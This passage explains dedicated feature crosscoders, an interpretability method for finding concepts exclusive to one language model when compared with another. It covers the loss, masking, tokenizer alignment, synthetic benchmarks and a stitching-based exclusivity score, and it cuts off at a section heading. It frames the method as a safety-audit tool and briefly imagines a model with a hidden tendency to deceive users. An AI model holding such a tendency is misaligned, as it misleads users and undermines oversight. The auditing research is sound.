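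In a DFC, researchers fix the size of each section before they know of any differences between the models, and no step of training checks whether a latent in one model's exclusive section has an equivalent in the other model. The dictionary analogy is misleading in this respect, because a lexicographer would put a word in the French-only section after checking that English has no equivalent, and the number of such words would determine the section's length.

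### Three sets of latents

The DFC divides the indices of its latents into three sets that do not overlap: $I_S$ for the shared partition, $I_A$ for the latents exclusive to model A and $I_B$ for those exclusive to model B. For the exclusive latents, the decoder vector for the other model is zero throughout training:

$$d_i^B = 0 \ \text{ for } i \in I_A, \qquad d_i^A = 0 \ \text{ for } i \in I_B$$

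Model A's reconstruction therefore uses only the shared and A-exclusive latents, and model B's uses only the shared and B-exclusive ones:

$$\hat{x}^A = b^A + \sum_{i \in I_S \cup I_A} f_i\, d_i^A, \qquad \hat{x}^B = b^B + \sum_{i \in I_S \cup I_B} f_i\, d_i^B$$

The loss is the usual pair of reconstruction errors, summed over tokens, plus the auxiliary term for dead latents with a weight $\alpha$:

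$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DFC}} = \sum_t \left( \|x^A - \hat{x}^A\|_2^2 + \|x^B - \hat{x}^B\|_2^2 \right) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The partition adds no term to this loss. If $I_A$ and $I_B$ are empty, the formula describes a standard BatchTopK crosscoder. If $I_S$ is empty instead, the two reconstructions share no latents, and the DFC amounts to two sparse autoencoders trained side by side.

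Jiralerspong and Bricken define a latent as strictly exclusive to A if it contributes nothing to the reconstruction of B. In a DFC, every latent in $I_A$ meets this condition from the first training step. The relative decoder norm is exactly 1 for every latent in $I_A$ and exactly 0 for every latent in $I_B$, so it provides no information about the exclusive partitions.

The measure can still be useful inside the shared partition, because shared latents can reconstruct both models but don't have to. A shared latent may end up with a long decoder vector for A and a very short one for B. An auditor who reads only the exclusive partitions could miss a difference captured in the shared partition.

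These formulas restrict only decoding, but the diagram of the DFC in Jiralerspong and Bricken shows that encoding is restricted as well. Each model's activations reach only the shared latents and that model's own exclusive latents, so whether an A-exclusive latent fires depends only on $x^A$. If only decoding were restricted, an A-exclusive latent could fire because of something in B's activation and use that information to help reconstruct A.

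### Where the gradient goes

Training adjusts each weight according to the gradient, which gives how much the loss would change if the weight changed slightly. Write $e^A = x^A - \hat{x}^A$ for A's error on a token and $e^B$ for B's. For a latent that is active on the token, the gradient with respect to its activation is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial f_i} = -2\left(d_i^A \cdot e^A + d_i^B \cdot e^B\right)$$

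leaving the auxiliary term aside. The encoder weights receive their training signal through $f_i$, so this expression determines what the latent learns to detect. For a shared latent, both products count, and training moves the latent towards a compromise between the two models. For an A-exclusive latent, $d_i^B$ is zero and the second product vanishes. However badly the crosscoder reconstructs B, that error sends no gradient to the latent.

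It isn't enough to start $d_i^B$ at zero and let training proceed, because the gradient with respect to the vector itself is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial d_i^B} = -2\, f_i\, e^B$$

This is nonzero on nearly every token where the latent fires, because B's reconstruction almost always has some error. The first update would give the latent a small vector for B, and B's error would then start to influence when the latent fires. This probably helps explain why even the most Llama-specific latents of the standard crosscoder had nonzero Qwen vectors. A latent for something only Llama represents can still slightly reduce Qwen's reconstruction error if it fires on text where that error tends to point in a consistent direction.

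An implementation therefore has to keep the zeros fixed. antebe1's page *cc-D8k-nol1-k45* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face documents independent code that does this with masks on both the encoder and the decoder. A mask is a grid of zeros and ones that multiplies the weights, so a weight multiplied by zero has no effect, whatever its value.

Even without a direct gradient from the other model, the exclusive latents still depend on it indirectly. B's error changes the shared latents, which change A's reconstruction, and the A-exclusive latents learn from the remaining error. They may also compete with other latents for the limited number of active places on each token. The partition does remove the pressure on an exclusive latent to become useful to both models, which Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' argument about limited capacity identifies as the source of the bias.

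### One token through a six-latent dictionary

The arithmetic is easier to follow in a very small DFC. Suppose model A's activations have three numbers and model B's have two, and the dictionary has four shared latents, one A-exclusive latent and one B-exclusive latent. The token is "Gambit" in a review of *The Queen's Gambit*, a television series about chess, and the dictionary keeps the three strongest latents on that token.

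Each model's encoder produces a reading for every latent it can reach. Jiralerspong and Bricken average the two models' readings before applying BatchTopK, and in this example a blocked reading counts as zero:

| Latent | Partition | Reading from A | Reading from B | Average | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, games | shared | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2, planning | shared | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
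| 3, computer code | shared | −2 | −1 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 4, contracts | shared | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 5, chess openings | A-exclusive | 2 | blocked | 1 | 1 |
| 6, television series | B-exclusive | blocked | 6 | 3 | 3 |

Latents 1, 5 and 6 have the highest averages and stay active. Latent 2 narrowly misses and drops to zero, although it detected something.

Let latent 1 have the decoder vectors $(1, 0, 1)$ for A and $(1, 1)$ for B. Latent 5 has $(0, 2, 0)$ for A and zero for B, and latent 6 has zero for A and $(1, 0)$ for B. Leaving out the constant terms, the reconstructions are

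$$\hat{x}^A = 2\,(1,0,1) + 1\,(0,2,0) = (2,2,2)$$

$$\hat{x}^B = 2\,(1,1) + 3\,(1,0) = (5,2)$$

If the true activations are $(3, 3, 2)$ and $(4.5, 2)$, A's error is $(1, 1, 0)$ and B's is $(-0.5, 0)$. The squared errors are 2 and 0.25, so this token adds 2.25 to the loss.

A's error changes latents 1 and 5. The gradient on latent 5's activation depends only on A's error and is $-2 \times 2 = -4$, so training adjusts the latent's encoder to respond more strongly to activations like this one. The gradient for latent 6 depends only on B's error and is $-2 \times (-0.5) = 1$, so training weakens its response a little.

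Latent 1 receives gradients from both models' errors. A's error contributes −2, which would strengthen the latent's response, and B's contributes 1, which would weaken it. The sum is −1, so the response grows, but by less than it would from A's error alone. But each of the latent's decoder vectors receives a gradient only from its own model's error. Latents 2, 3 and 4 did not fire, so this token does not update them.

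The fixed zero prevents latent 5 from acquiring a nonzero vector for B. In a standard crosscoder with the same numbers, if that vector happened to be zero, its gradient would be $-2 \times 1 \times (-0.5, 0) = (1, 0)$, and a plain gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 would change it to $(-0.1, 0)$. The latent for chess openings would then correct an overshoot in B's reconstruction that came from the television latent, although B has no representation of chess openings in this example.

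### The size of the partitions

Researchers set the size of each exclusive partition by hand, as a percentage of the dictionary, and it stays fixed during training. Jiralerspong and Bricken used 5 percent per model for their main results, which gave each model 6,554 of the 131,072 latents and left 117,964 shared. They also trained versions with 3 percent (about 3,900 latents per model) and 1 percent (about 1,300), and what they recovered depended partly on the percentage.

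A DFC gives both models the same number of exclusive latents, regardless of how many features are actually unique to each. A count of 6,554 latents exclusive to Qwen is therefore a setting, not evidence about Qwen. In a standard crosscoder, the number of exclusive latents is an outcome of training, though it depends heavily on the objective and the sparsity. With a DFC, researchers have to learn about the models from what the exclusive latents represent.

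There is no obvious way to choose the percentage of latents to make exclusive. If the exclusive partition is too small, it won't have room for all the real differences, and those that occur in little of the text will tend to be left out. If it is too large, training will use the spare latents for something else. The ideal size depends on how many differences there are, which is what the researchers are trying to find out. antebe1 tried exclusive shares of 3, 5 and 10 percent in a set of 48 crosscoders that compare Qwen2.5-3B with a version fine-tuned to use tools. The 48 runs also vary dictionary size and the number of active latents, and 12 of them are standard crosscoders for comparison. Sweeps like this are practical with dictionaries of 8,192 or 16,384 latents, but they would take much longer with 131,072.

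### What can fill the exclusive places

Training a DFC does not test whether a concept in $I_A$ is also present in B. For reconstructing A's activations, an A-exclusive latent is an ordinary SAE latent, and capturing any recurring pattern in those activations will reduce the reconstruction error, even if B has the same pattern. The loss does favor putting common concepts in the shared partition, but less strongly than it first appears.

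As in any BatchTopK crosscoder, a concept duplicated in the two exclusive partitions uses two active latents on a token, while a shared latent would use one. The crosscoder can also learn the concept in only one exclusive partition and omit it for the other model, which uses one active latent but removes only about half as much error.

Duplicating a concept uses an extra active place, so the crosscoder has to drop another latent from the token. With 200 active latents, the weakest might remove just 0.05 of squared error, and the duplication would then add only 0.05 to the error on that token. It also frees a place in the shared partition, which training can give to a concept that otherwise had none. If the exclusive partitions have places with no better use, the exchange can lower the total loss. The same reasoning applies to concepts that never had one of the 117,964 shared places, since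 reconstructing a concept for only one model still reduces the error.

Training favors duplicating a concept more strongly when the models use it on partly different text. Standard crosscoders learn mirror latents in this situation, and a DFC's model-exclusive partitions can hold them.

If A has only 500 concepts that B lacks, then over 6,000 of A's exclusive latents will represent something else or remain unused. These deductions from the loss do not establish how often duplication happens in practice, but Jiralerspong and Bricken found mirror latents in preliminary comparisons of base and fine-tuned models. They recommend the method for screening, with separate checks on whatever it flags.

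An added sparsity penalty on the exclusive latents could discourage duplication. Half of the partitioned crosscoders in antebe1's set have this penalty, and the other half don't. However, the penalty applies to every exclusive latent, so it would also make real differences harder to learn.

### How the 200 active latents are chosen

The argument about active places assumes that shared and exclusive latents compete for the same 200 places. Jiralerspong and Bricken give a single value of $k$ but do not specify whether BatchTopK selects from the whole dictionary or from each partition separately. They used the same settings for the standard crosscoder and the DFC, which is consistent with a single selection but doesn't prove it. antebe1 describes a separate implementation in which the encoder makes one selection from all the latents and the partitioned versions add only the masks, but the original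 code may select differently.

How to read the results depends on whether active latents are chosen in a single selection across the whole dictionary or by a separate quota for each partition. Suppose the quotas were proportional to partition size, with 180 active latents for the shared partition and 10 for each model's exclusive partition. An exclusive latent could then never displace a shared one, and a concept duplicated in the exclusive partitions would compete only with other exclusive latents. Each exclusive partition would also average 10 active latents per token, even in text that both models represent similarly. With a single selection, exclusive latents can stay inactive throughout such text, so a passage where many of them fire is informative.

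A single selection has its own drawback if the code averages the readings over both models, because it then favors shared latents. In the six-latent example, a reading of 2 from each model gives a shared latent a score of 2, but a reading of 2 from A gives an A-exclusive latent a score of only 1. Exclusive latents have the same handicap in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, where the score includes the decoder lengths. If the score ignores decoder length, as the DFC's description suggests, larger encoder weights can compensate, because doubling an exclusive latent's activation and halving its decoder vector leaves its contribution to the reconstruction unchanged. The handicap does not arise if the code averages only over the models a latent can read.

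### Pairing activations across tokenizers

To pair activations from models that split text differently, Jiralerspong and Bricken wrote a procedure that works through both token sequences from left to right:

1. Skip special tokens and tokens that contain only whitespace.
2. Convert the current token of each model back into text. If the two texts match, store both activations and move on by one token in each sequence.
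3. If they don't match, widen the window with the shorter text by one token and compare again. Repeat this until the texts match or neither window can grow.
4. After a match, store the activation at the last token of each window and continue behind the windows. If no match exists, stop and keep the pairs found so far.

If model A tokenizes "1989" as one token and model B splits it into "198" and "9", the procedure first compares "1989" with "198", which don't match. B's text is shorter, so the procedure adds "9" to B's window, and the texts now match. It then stores A's activation at "1989" and B's activation at "9".

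Both windows may have to grow before their text matches. Suppose A splits a word into "un" and "believable", and B splits it into "unbel", "iev" and "able". A's text is shorter, so its window grows to "unbelievable". B's text is now shorter, so its window grows twice to reach the same word. The stored pair is A's activation at "believable" and B's at "able".

The procedure takes the last token because attention brings in information from earlier tokens but never from later ones. At "9", model B has already processed "198" and can represent the whole year, while at "198" the final digit isn't yet available. Jiralerspong and Bricken say only that they hope the last activation captures the whole window. B's activation at "198" never enters training, so anything B represents there but doesn't carry forward is lost. A model that splits words into more pieces loses more activations this way, so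 the procedure may slightly underrepresent what that model does with fragments.

In a test on 1,000 texts, the procedure completely aligned 992 for the Llama and Qwen pair and 991 for the GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B pair. A text that fails near its end still contributes the token pairs before that point. Of the 17 failures across both pairs of models, 14 were in chat transcripts and 14 involved special characters such as curly quotation marks, box-drawing symbols and emoji made of several code points.

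Six of the 17 failures involved text wholly or partly in a language other than English, mostly Korean or Chinese. Frequent failures of this kind would be a concern when comparing American and Chinese models, but six in 2,000 attempts can hardly affect the result. A high success rate shows only that the procedure paired identical stretches of text, not that the two activations in a pair represent comparable information.

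### Activations and their scale

For each comparison, Jiralerspong and Bricken collected 100 million aligned pairs. Half came from FineWeb, a large collection of web text, and half from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of a million real conversations with chatbots. The web text covers a wide range of subjects, and the conversations contain the requests, answers and refusals in which chat models are likely to differ. Both models process the same existing text, so a concept can get a latent only if processing such text activates it. A behavior that appears only when a model writes its own answers might leave little trace. Delta-Crosscoder avoids this problem by training on the models' own answers.

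The activations come from the residual stream near the middle of each network. The second comparison used layer 12 of GPT-OSS-20B and layer 16 of the DeepSeek model. The crosscoder is trained on only one layer from each model, so it could label a concept as exclusive if one model computes it by the chosen layer and the other computes it a few layers later.

Models also differ in the size of their activations. If B's vectors were ten times as long as A's, the same relative error would count a hundred times as much for B, and training would mostly improve B's reconstruction. The researchers therefore rescale each model's activations so that the median length is

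$$\sqrt{\frac{d_A + d_B}{2}}$$

where $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the two widths. Llama and Qwen both have a width of 4,096, so the target is 64. For GPT-OSS-20B and the DeepSeek model, it is about 59. The median is a sensible choice because a few enormous vectors could distort an average.

Some of Qwen's activations were up to ten times as long as the median, especially at the first token of a text. In a batch of 2,048 pairs, one vector ten times the median length would account for almost 5 percent of Qwen's total squared error if the crosscoder's relative error were the same for every vector. To prevent this, each training step excludes from the loss any activation more than twice as long as the batch's median.

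A cutoff based on activation length removes outliers wherever they occur in a text. This is more thorough than dropping only the first token, which made little difference in the Qwen model that Delisle and Tan examined. However, the crosscoder learns nothing from the excluded tokens, so the DFC would miss anything meaningful that a model represented with unusually long activations.

### Sparsity and dead latents

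At the start of training, the latents point in random directions, and a strict limit of 200 active latents per token would leave most of them with little chance to learn. Jiralerspong and Bricken begin with 1,000 active latents per token, lower the number steadily to 200 over the first 5,000 steps, and keep it there for the remaining 95,000.

Some latents stop firing. A latent that never ranks among the strongest gets no gradient from the reconstruction errors, so it cannot improve and wastes a place in the dictionary. The code counts a latent as dead when it has not fired for 10 million tokens, or about 4,900 steps at 2,048 pairs per step. The long wait keeps the code from counting latents for rare concepts as dead, since these may be useful even if they go a while without firing.

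The auxiliary loss gives dead latents a task of their own. The code takes the error $e$ left by the active latents and passes it through the encoder weights of the dead ones. It keeps the $k_{\text{aux}}$ strongest responses and uses them to build a reconstruction $\hat{e}$ of the error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \|e - \hat{e}\|_2^2$$

This term enters the total loss with a weight of $\alpha = 0.03$ and adds about 10 percent to the computation. It gives the dead latents a gradient that moves them towards patterns the dictionary doesn't yet cover, and they may become strong enough to fire on their own. The paper is inconsistent about how many dead latents take part. Its text gives $k_{\text{aux}} = 512$, a value from earlier work on SAEs, but the settings listed for the GPT-OSS comparison give 1,744. The second number is exactly half the average width of the two models, so it seems to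 come from a rule rather than a typing error.

In a DFC, the auxiliary loss also affects what the exclusive partitions learn. If the masks also apply to the auxiliary reconstruction, a dead A-exclusive latent learns only from A's remaining error. That error is mostly whatever the dictionary has failed to capture about A, whether or not B has it too. The auxiliary loss therefore pushes dead exclusive latents back into use even when there are no real differences left to learn.

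### Optimization and cost

The other settings are conventional. Training uses the Adam optimizer with a learning rate of 0.0001, reached after 1,000 warm-up steps, and decoder vectors start with a length scale of 0.4. It runs for 100,000 steps of 2,048 pairs, or about 205 million pairs in total, which is roughly two passes through the data. Jiralerspong and Bricken used the same settings for the standard crosscoder, so a difference between the two designs is more likely to come from the partition than from how they were trained, though random variation between runs could also cause it.

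Collecting the activations for one pair of models took about a day on three Nvidia H100 GPUs, and training each crosscoder took about another day on one. A first comparison therefore takes roughly 96 GPU-hours, and each further run on the same activations, with a new random seed or partition size, takes about 24. The paper reports five crosscoders in its final experiments but describes seven: a standard crosscoder, three DFCs with different partition sizes, two repeats with new seeds and one DFC for the second pair of models.

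Labelling the latents took about 500,000 queries to Claude Opus 4.1 per experiment, or nearly four per latent. At commercial prices, these queries would probably cost far more than the processor time. An auditor interested only in differences between the models could avoid most of this cost by labelling only the two exclusive partitions, which together hold a tenth of the latents.

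## Tests on synthetic data with known answers

Nobody has a list of the concepts that Qwen represents and Llama lacks, so researchers cannot count what a crosscoder misses on real models. Jiralerspong and Bricken also built artificial activations from concepts they had chosen, and checked which of these each crosscoder found. Low reconstruction error does not show that a method has found the right concepts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), three of four SAE designs explained 71 percent of the variance in synthetic activations but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features used to build them.

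### Two artificial models

The data follow a 2022 recipe by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge for testing SAEs. Their code is proprietary, but *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* provides a public version that would be a good starting point for rebuilding the experiment.

Jiralerspong and Bricken start with 2,048 concepts, each a random direction in 256 dimensions. To make one, they draw 256 numbers from a normal distribution and divide the resulting vector by its length:

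$$c_i = \frac{u_i}{\|u_i\|_2}, \qquad u_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_{256})$$

There are eight concepts for every dimension, so the concepts have to be in superposition. Each model has 51 exclusive concepts (2.5 percent of the total), and both models share the remaining 1,946.

Model A uses the vectors as they are. For model B, the researchers pass every vector through the same random affine map, which multiplies it by a matrix $M$ and adds a fixed shift $b$:

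$$c_i'' = \gamma\,(M c_i + b)$$

The entries of $M$ have a variance of 0.25, those of $b$ have a standard deviation of 0.1, and $\gamma$ restores the original median length. After this step, the two versions of a shared concept point in unrelated directions, as they would in models from different families.

Each pair of activations then comes about as follows:

1. Draw log-odds for all concepts from a normal distribution with covariance $LL^T + I$, where $L$ has ten columns of random numbers, and convert them to probabilities. The ten columns make some concepts more likely to occur together.
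2. Multiply each probability by $\exp(-0.001\,r)$, where $r$ is the concept's place in a random order. The last concept in the order ends up about an eighth as likely as the first, other things being equal.
3. Rescale the probabilities so that they add up to the desired number of active concepts, with a minimum of 0.0001 for each.
4. Switch each concept on or off at random according to its probability, and give each active concept a strength between 0 and 1.
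5. Add up the active concepts' vectors, weighted by strength, separately for each model, and add a little noise.

Suppose concepts 12 and 305, which are shared, come up with strengths 0.9 and 0.4, and the A-exclusive concept 2,000 comes up with strength 0.7. Apart from the noise, the pair is

$$x^A = 0.9\,c_{12} + 0.4\,c_{305} + 0.7\,c_{2000}, \qquad x^B = 0.9\,c_{12}'' + 0.4\,c_{305}''$$

The published description does not fully specify how to generate the synthetic data. The text sets a target of 5 active concepts per data point, but the table of settings gives a hundredth of the number of concepts, or about 20. It is also unclear whether the probabilities are drawn once or redrawn for every data point. With a single draw, concepts would have related frequencies but fire independently of one another.

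### What counts as finding a concept

A latent counts as recovering a concept if the cosine between its decoder vector and the concept's vector is above 0.8. Chance matches are very unlikely, because two random directions in 256 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.06. However, a latent that mixes concepts can still pass. For example, a latent that combines two perpendicular concepts with weights of 4 and 2.9 has a cosine of 0.81 with the first, although the second makes up about a third of its squared length.

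The researchers label a latent exclusive to A if its relative decoder norm is above 0.8, and exclusive to B if it is below 0.2. Recall is the share of exclusive concepts that at least one latent recovers. The false-positive rate is the share of latents labelled exclusive that do not recover an exclusive concept. For example, if a crosscoder labels 60 latents exclusive and 45 of them recover exclusive concepts, its false-positive rate is 25 percent.

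As defined, recall does not depend on the labels. This makes the comparison fairer in one respect, because a design can't improve its recall just by labeling more latents exclusive. But recall can also include concepts whose latents are labeled "shared", which an auditor who reads only the exclusive latents would miss.

The cosine rule also ignores when a latent fires. A latent that points in the right direction but fires at the wrong times would pass the 0.8 test and mislead anyone who labels it from the texts on which it fires. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses two stricter measures for synthetic data. One pairs latents with true features one to one and averages their cosines. The other measures how closely a latent's firing matches that of the true feature it correlates with best.

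### The three designs compared

Jiralerspong and Bricken compared the DFC with a standard crosscoder and with designated shared features at several dictionary sizes, using 800 million activation pairs and averaging the results over five random seeds. They had to adapt designated shared features because BatchTopK has no sparsity penalty to lower for the tied latents. Instead, they let the tied latents, which made up 10 percent of the dictionary, fill more than their proportional share of the active places. They tried 1.5, 2, 3 and 4 times that share and kept 2, which gave the best recovery.

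The DFC recovered more exclusive concepts than either alternative, and its lead was clearest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts. This result fits the capacity argument well, and Jiralerspong and Bricken think this setting is the most likely to match real conditions.

The lead over designated shared features is less informative than the lead over the standard crosscoder. A tied latent has the same decoder vector in both models, but the affine map gives each shared concept unrelated directions in the two models. A vector halfway between those directions has a cosine of about 0.71 with each and recovers neither. A vector along A's direction recovers the concept in A but adds error to B's reconstruction. If the researchers tied the vectors as they describe, the tied latents, a tenth of that dictionary, were nearly useless for shared concepts. Designated shared features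 were meant for fine-tuned pairs, and this experiment has little bearing on how they perform there.

The DFC's better recall usually came with a higher false-positive rate. Some false positives were shared concepts in latents labelled exclusive, and others were latents that matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that the unmatched latents might be easy to filter out in real models, because a language model would struggle to describe what they respond to. This is plausible for noise, but a latent that mixes two exclusive concepts equally also counts as unmatched, and discarding it would lose evidence of two real differences.

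Shared concepts labelled exclusive are the more worrying errors, because such latents can be perfectly interpretable. Mirror latents can arise when two models use the same concept on different text. That can't explain these errors, because in the synthetic data a shared concept is always active in both models at once and at the same strength. The likely cause is spare latents in the exclusive partitions, which training can use for shared concepts. A shared concept in an exclusive partition of a real DFC therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the models use it differently.

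### The size of the exclusive partitions

How often this happens should depend on how many exclusive latents there are for each truly exclusive concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken do not give the partition size for the synthetic experiment. The number of exclusive latents per model would be as follows for three example dictionaries, if the partitions had either the true share of 2.5 percent or the 5 percent used for the main comparisons of real models:

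| Latents in the dictionary | 2.5% per model | 5% per model | Truly exclusive concepts per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 26 | 51 | 51 |
| 2,048 | 51 | 102 | 51 |
| 4,096 | 102 | 205 | 51 |

With 2,048 latents and exclusive partitions of 5 percent, half of the exclusive latents would have no exclusive concept of their own. They could duplicate another latent's concept, stay inactive or become false positives. With 1,024 latents and exclusive partitions of 2.5 percent, those partitions could hold at most about half of the exclusive concepts if each latent recovered one, though the shared partition might hold a few more.

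The trade-off between recall and false positives is therefore partly arithmetic, and someone who knows the true share can choose a good point on it. If the researchers set the partitions to 2.5 percent, they gave the DFC information that no auditor would have. If they set them higher, the extra false positives are partly a result of that choice. Tests with partitions deliberately too small and too large would have been useful, because partitions for real models will be one or the other.

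### Exclusive concepts come late

The researchers also tracked recovery during training, using dictionaries of 2,048 latents, one for each concept. All three designs learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones, with the shortest delay in the DFC.

This is the most direct evidence so far for the bias towards shared latents. On real models, a crosscoder might learn exclusive concepts late because they are rare. Here the random order in step 2 does not depend on which concepts are exclusive, so exclusive and shared concepts are about equally frequent on average. The remaining difference is that learning an exclusive concept reduces only one model's error. The DFC does not change this, which is probably why some delay remains.

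A delay is harmless if training continues long enough and free latents remain at the end. If the dictionary is too small, shared concepts may have taken all the latents by then. The synthetic experiment also has many examples of each concept. If about 20 concepts are active at a time, an average concept occurs in around 8 million of the 800 million pairs. The crosscoders for real models were trained on 100 million pairs, so a concept that occurs on one token in a million would appear in only about 100 of them, and a crosscoder that starts learning it late could fail to learn it at all.

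### What the synthetic data make easy

The affine map adds little difficulty for a crosscoder, because each model has its own decoder and training never compares a direction in A with a direction in B. The task would have been about as difficult if the researchers had drawn fresh random vectors for B. The experiment confirms that the DFC works without common coordinates, but it doesn't show that the DFC can handle two models that split the same information into different features.

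In the synthetic data, every concept is a single direction that is either fully present in the other model or completely missing from it. Real models may also represent a concept weakly, spread it over several directions or compute it a few layers later. The tests therefore don't cover cases where it is unclear which directions the dictionary should count as exclusive, such as when one model has a single direction for banks and the other has separate directions for lenders and riverbanks.

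The concepts are also close to independent. If the probabilities are redrawn for each data point, the published settings imply that a typical pair of concepts occurs together only about 6 percent more or less often than it would by chance. Stronger correlations cause other errors. In the toy models of *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), when one feature correlated with four others, the SAE mixed some of it into the latents for those four, which did not happen when the features were uncorrelated. A crosscoder with the same weakness might blend an exclusive concept with the shared concepts that usually accompany it, for example Chinese censorship with Chinese politics in general.

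Harder test data now exist, at least for single models. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) combines superposition with correlated features and with hierarchies of general and more specific features. It was designed partly because earlier toy studies each used their own data, so their results could not be compared. The DFC experiment has the same problem. A good next test would be a two-model version of the benchmark, in which both models have a general concept but only one has a specific form of it.

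Sharkey, Braun and Millidge's work, the source of the recipe, gives a reason for caution. According to a replication of that work, their method succeeded on simulated data but at first worked poorly on real models.

### Is recall worth the false positives?

Jiralerspong and Bricken consider the trade-off a good one for safety audits. A missed difference could be a dangerous behavior that reaches the public, whereas a false alarm only wastes the time spent checking it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a standard crosscoder finds 20 of 51 real differences with 10 false alarms, and a DFC finds 35 with 60 false alarms. With the DFC, the auditor finds 15 more differences but has to check 95 latents instead of 30. If each check takes an hour and one of those 15 differences is a hidden tendency to deceive users, few people would object to the extra 65 hours.

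The argument becomes weaker as the list gets longer. The two exclusive partitions in the real comparisons hold about 13,100 latents, and Anthropic says that only a small fraction of what a comparison flags may correspond to meaningful risks. For one of their main findings, Jiralerspong and Bricken steered with a latent on 30 prompts at 17 strengths, producing 510 responses to grade. Doing this for every exclusive latent would take about 6.7 million responses. An auditor has to use a faster filter first, such as asking a language model which descriptions sound worrying, and that filter will also miss some real differences. If the DFC finds 80 percent of the real differences and the filter keeps 60 percent of those, the audit finds 48 percent.

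Jiralerspong and Bricken propose causal validation as a way to filter out spurious latents, but it doesn't work for every kind of false positive. Steering may well expose a latent that matches nothing. But a latent for a shared concept, wrongly placed in A's exclusive partition, can still steer A as expected, because A does have the concept. Detecting this error requires looking for the same concept in B, so the screening has to test both models.

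## Measured comparisons on real models

Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a standard crosscoder and a DFC with 5 percent exclusive partitions on the same activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They had no list of true differences between the models, so they judged both designs by indirect measures. The most important measure tests whether an exclusive latent still works after they transfer it to the other model, which is roughly the check on model B that is needed given the synthetic results.

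### Overall quality

The partition could have made the dictionary worse, since a tenth of its latents can reconstruct only one model. By the usual measures, though, the DFC lost nothing:

| Measure | Standard crosscoder | DFC |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of variance explained | 0.817 | 0.817 |
| Dead latents | 5.6% | 5.0% |
| Detection score | 87.77% | 87.78% |

The fraction of variance explained compares the reconstruction error with how much the activations vary in the first place:

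$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\text{variance of the activations}}$$

The fraction of variance explained is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. Both crosscoders leave 18 percent of the variance unexplained, so neither can reveal a difference between the models that lies entirely in that part. A high fraction also doesn't prove that the latents are the right ones, as the synthetic tests of SAEs showed.

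About 6,600 of the DFC's 131,072 latents are dead at the end of training. About 21 percent of the Llama-exclusive latents and 9.5 percent of the Qwen-exclusive ones are dead. The exclusive partitions make up a tenth of the dictionary but, if both counts use the same definition of "dead", contain three tenths of its dead latents. Perhaps there was too little for the exclusive latents to learn. But the comparison of GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B used partitions of the same size and had only 29 dead exclusive latents, so partition size alone doesn't explain the high share here.

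The detection score measures how well a written description fits a latent. Claude Opus 4.1 receives the description and 20 texts, ten on which the latent fires most strongly and ten random ones, and decides which texts match. The score is the share it sorts correctly, so guessing gives about 50 percent. Jiralerspong and Bricken call a latent interpretable if Claude sorts at least 16 of the 20 correctly.

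This test is fairly easy to pass. Claude also writes the description from the latent's ten strongest texts, apparently the same ones used in the test, and a random web page or chat rarely resembles them. A latent that fires strongly on chess and weakly on a hundred other subjects could pass.

### The exclusivity score

None of these metrics measures exclusivity, and the relative decoder norm can't be used to compare the crosscoders because the DFC fixes it in advance. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore devised an exclusivity score that does not depend on either crosscoder. They used model stitching, which trains a direct affine map from one model's activation space to the other's. If a Llama latent's direction, translated by this map, has the same effect on Qwen's behavior as the original has on Llama's, the latent is probably not specific to Llama.

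The stitching method comes from Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, who used it to move SAEs and steering vectors between models of different sizes. They train two maps together, one in each direction:

$$T_{AB}(x^A) = W_{AB}\,x^A + b_{AB}, \qquad T_{BA}(x^B) = W_{BA}\,x^B + b_{BA}$$

For each pair of activations, the loss is

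$$\mathcal{L} = \|T_{AB}(x^A) - x^B\|^2 + \|T_{BA}(x^B) - x^A\|^2 + \mu\left(\|T_{BA}(T_{AB}(x^A)) - x^A\|^2 + \|T_{AB}(T_{BA}(x^B)) - x^B\|^2\right)$$

up to constant factors. The first two terms reward accurate translation. The terms in brackets reward maps that undo each other, so that an activation translated from A to B and back ends up near where it started, and $\mu$ sets how much this counts. The maps contain no dictionary and no sparsity rule. For Llama and Qwen, each is a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers plus a constant vector.

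The score for a Llama latent then comes about in six steps:

1. Train the maps on paired activations from a separate dataset.
2. Translate the latent's decoder vector $d$ into Qwen's space, which gives $d' = W d + b$.
3. Steer Llama with $d$ and Qwen with $d'$. Each model answers three open prompts ("What's on your mind?", "What do you want to talk about?" and "Tell me something") at eleven strengths from 0 to 10, which makes 33 responses per model.
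4. Have Claude Opus 4.1 rate from 1 to 5 how interpretable the effect on Llama is, and drop the latent if the rating is below 3.
5. Have Claude rate from 1 to 5 how similar the effects on the two models are.
6. Subtract the similarity from 6.

A score of 1 therefore means the effect transfers almost perfectly, and a score of 5 means it doesn't transfer at all. Steering with a latent that responds to legal language about time limits and problems made both models fixate on the word "problem", and the latent scored 1. A latent for three-dimensional vectors scored 2. With strong steering, Llama described itself as a 3D plane and a scalar, while Qwen kept repeating "vector" and coordinates. A latent for question-and-answer dialogue scored 4, because Llama talked about whether it was functioning while Qwen talked about being an AI assistant.

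Open prompts suit the purpose because they allow almost any topic. The usable range of steering strengths is narrow. In the published examples, strength 3 mostly has no clear effect, and by strength 7 much of the text is gibberish. Claude is instructed to judge only the subject that steering pushes each model towards, and to ignore incoherence and the strength at which an effect begins. Jiralerspong and Bricken checked 25 of its ratings by hand for agreement with human judgment.

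### How the two designs scored

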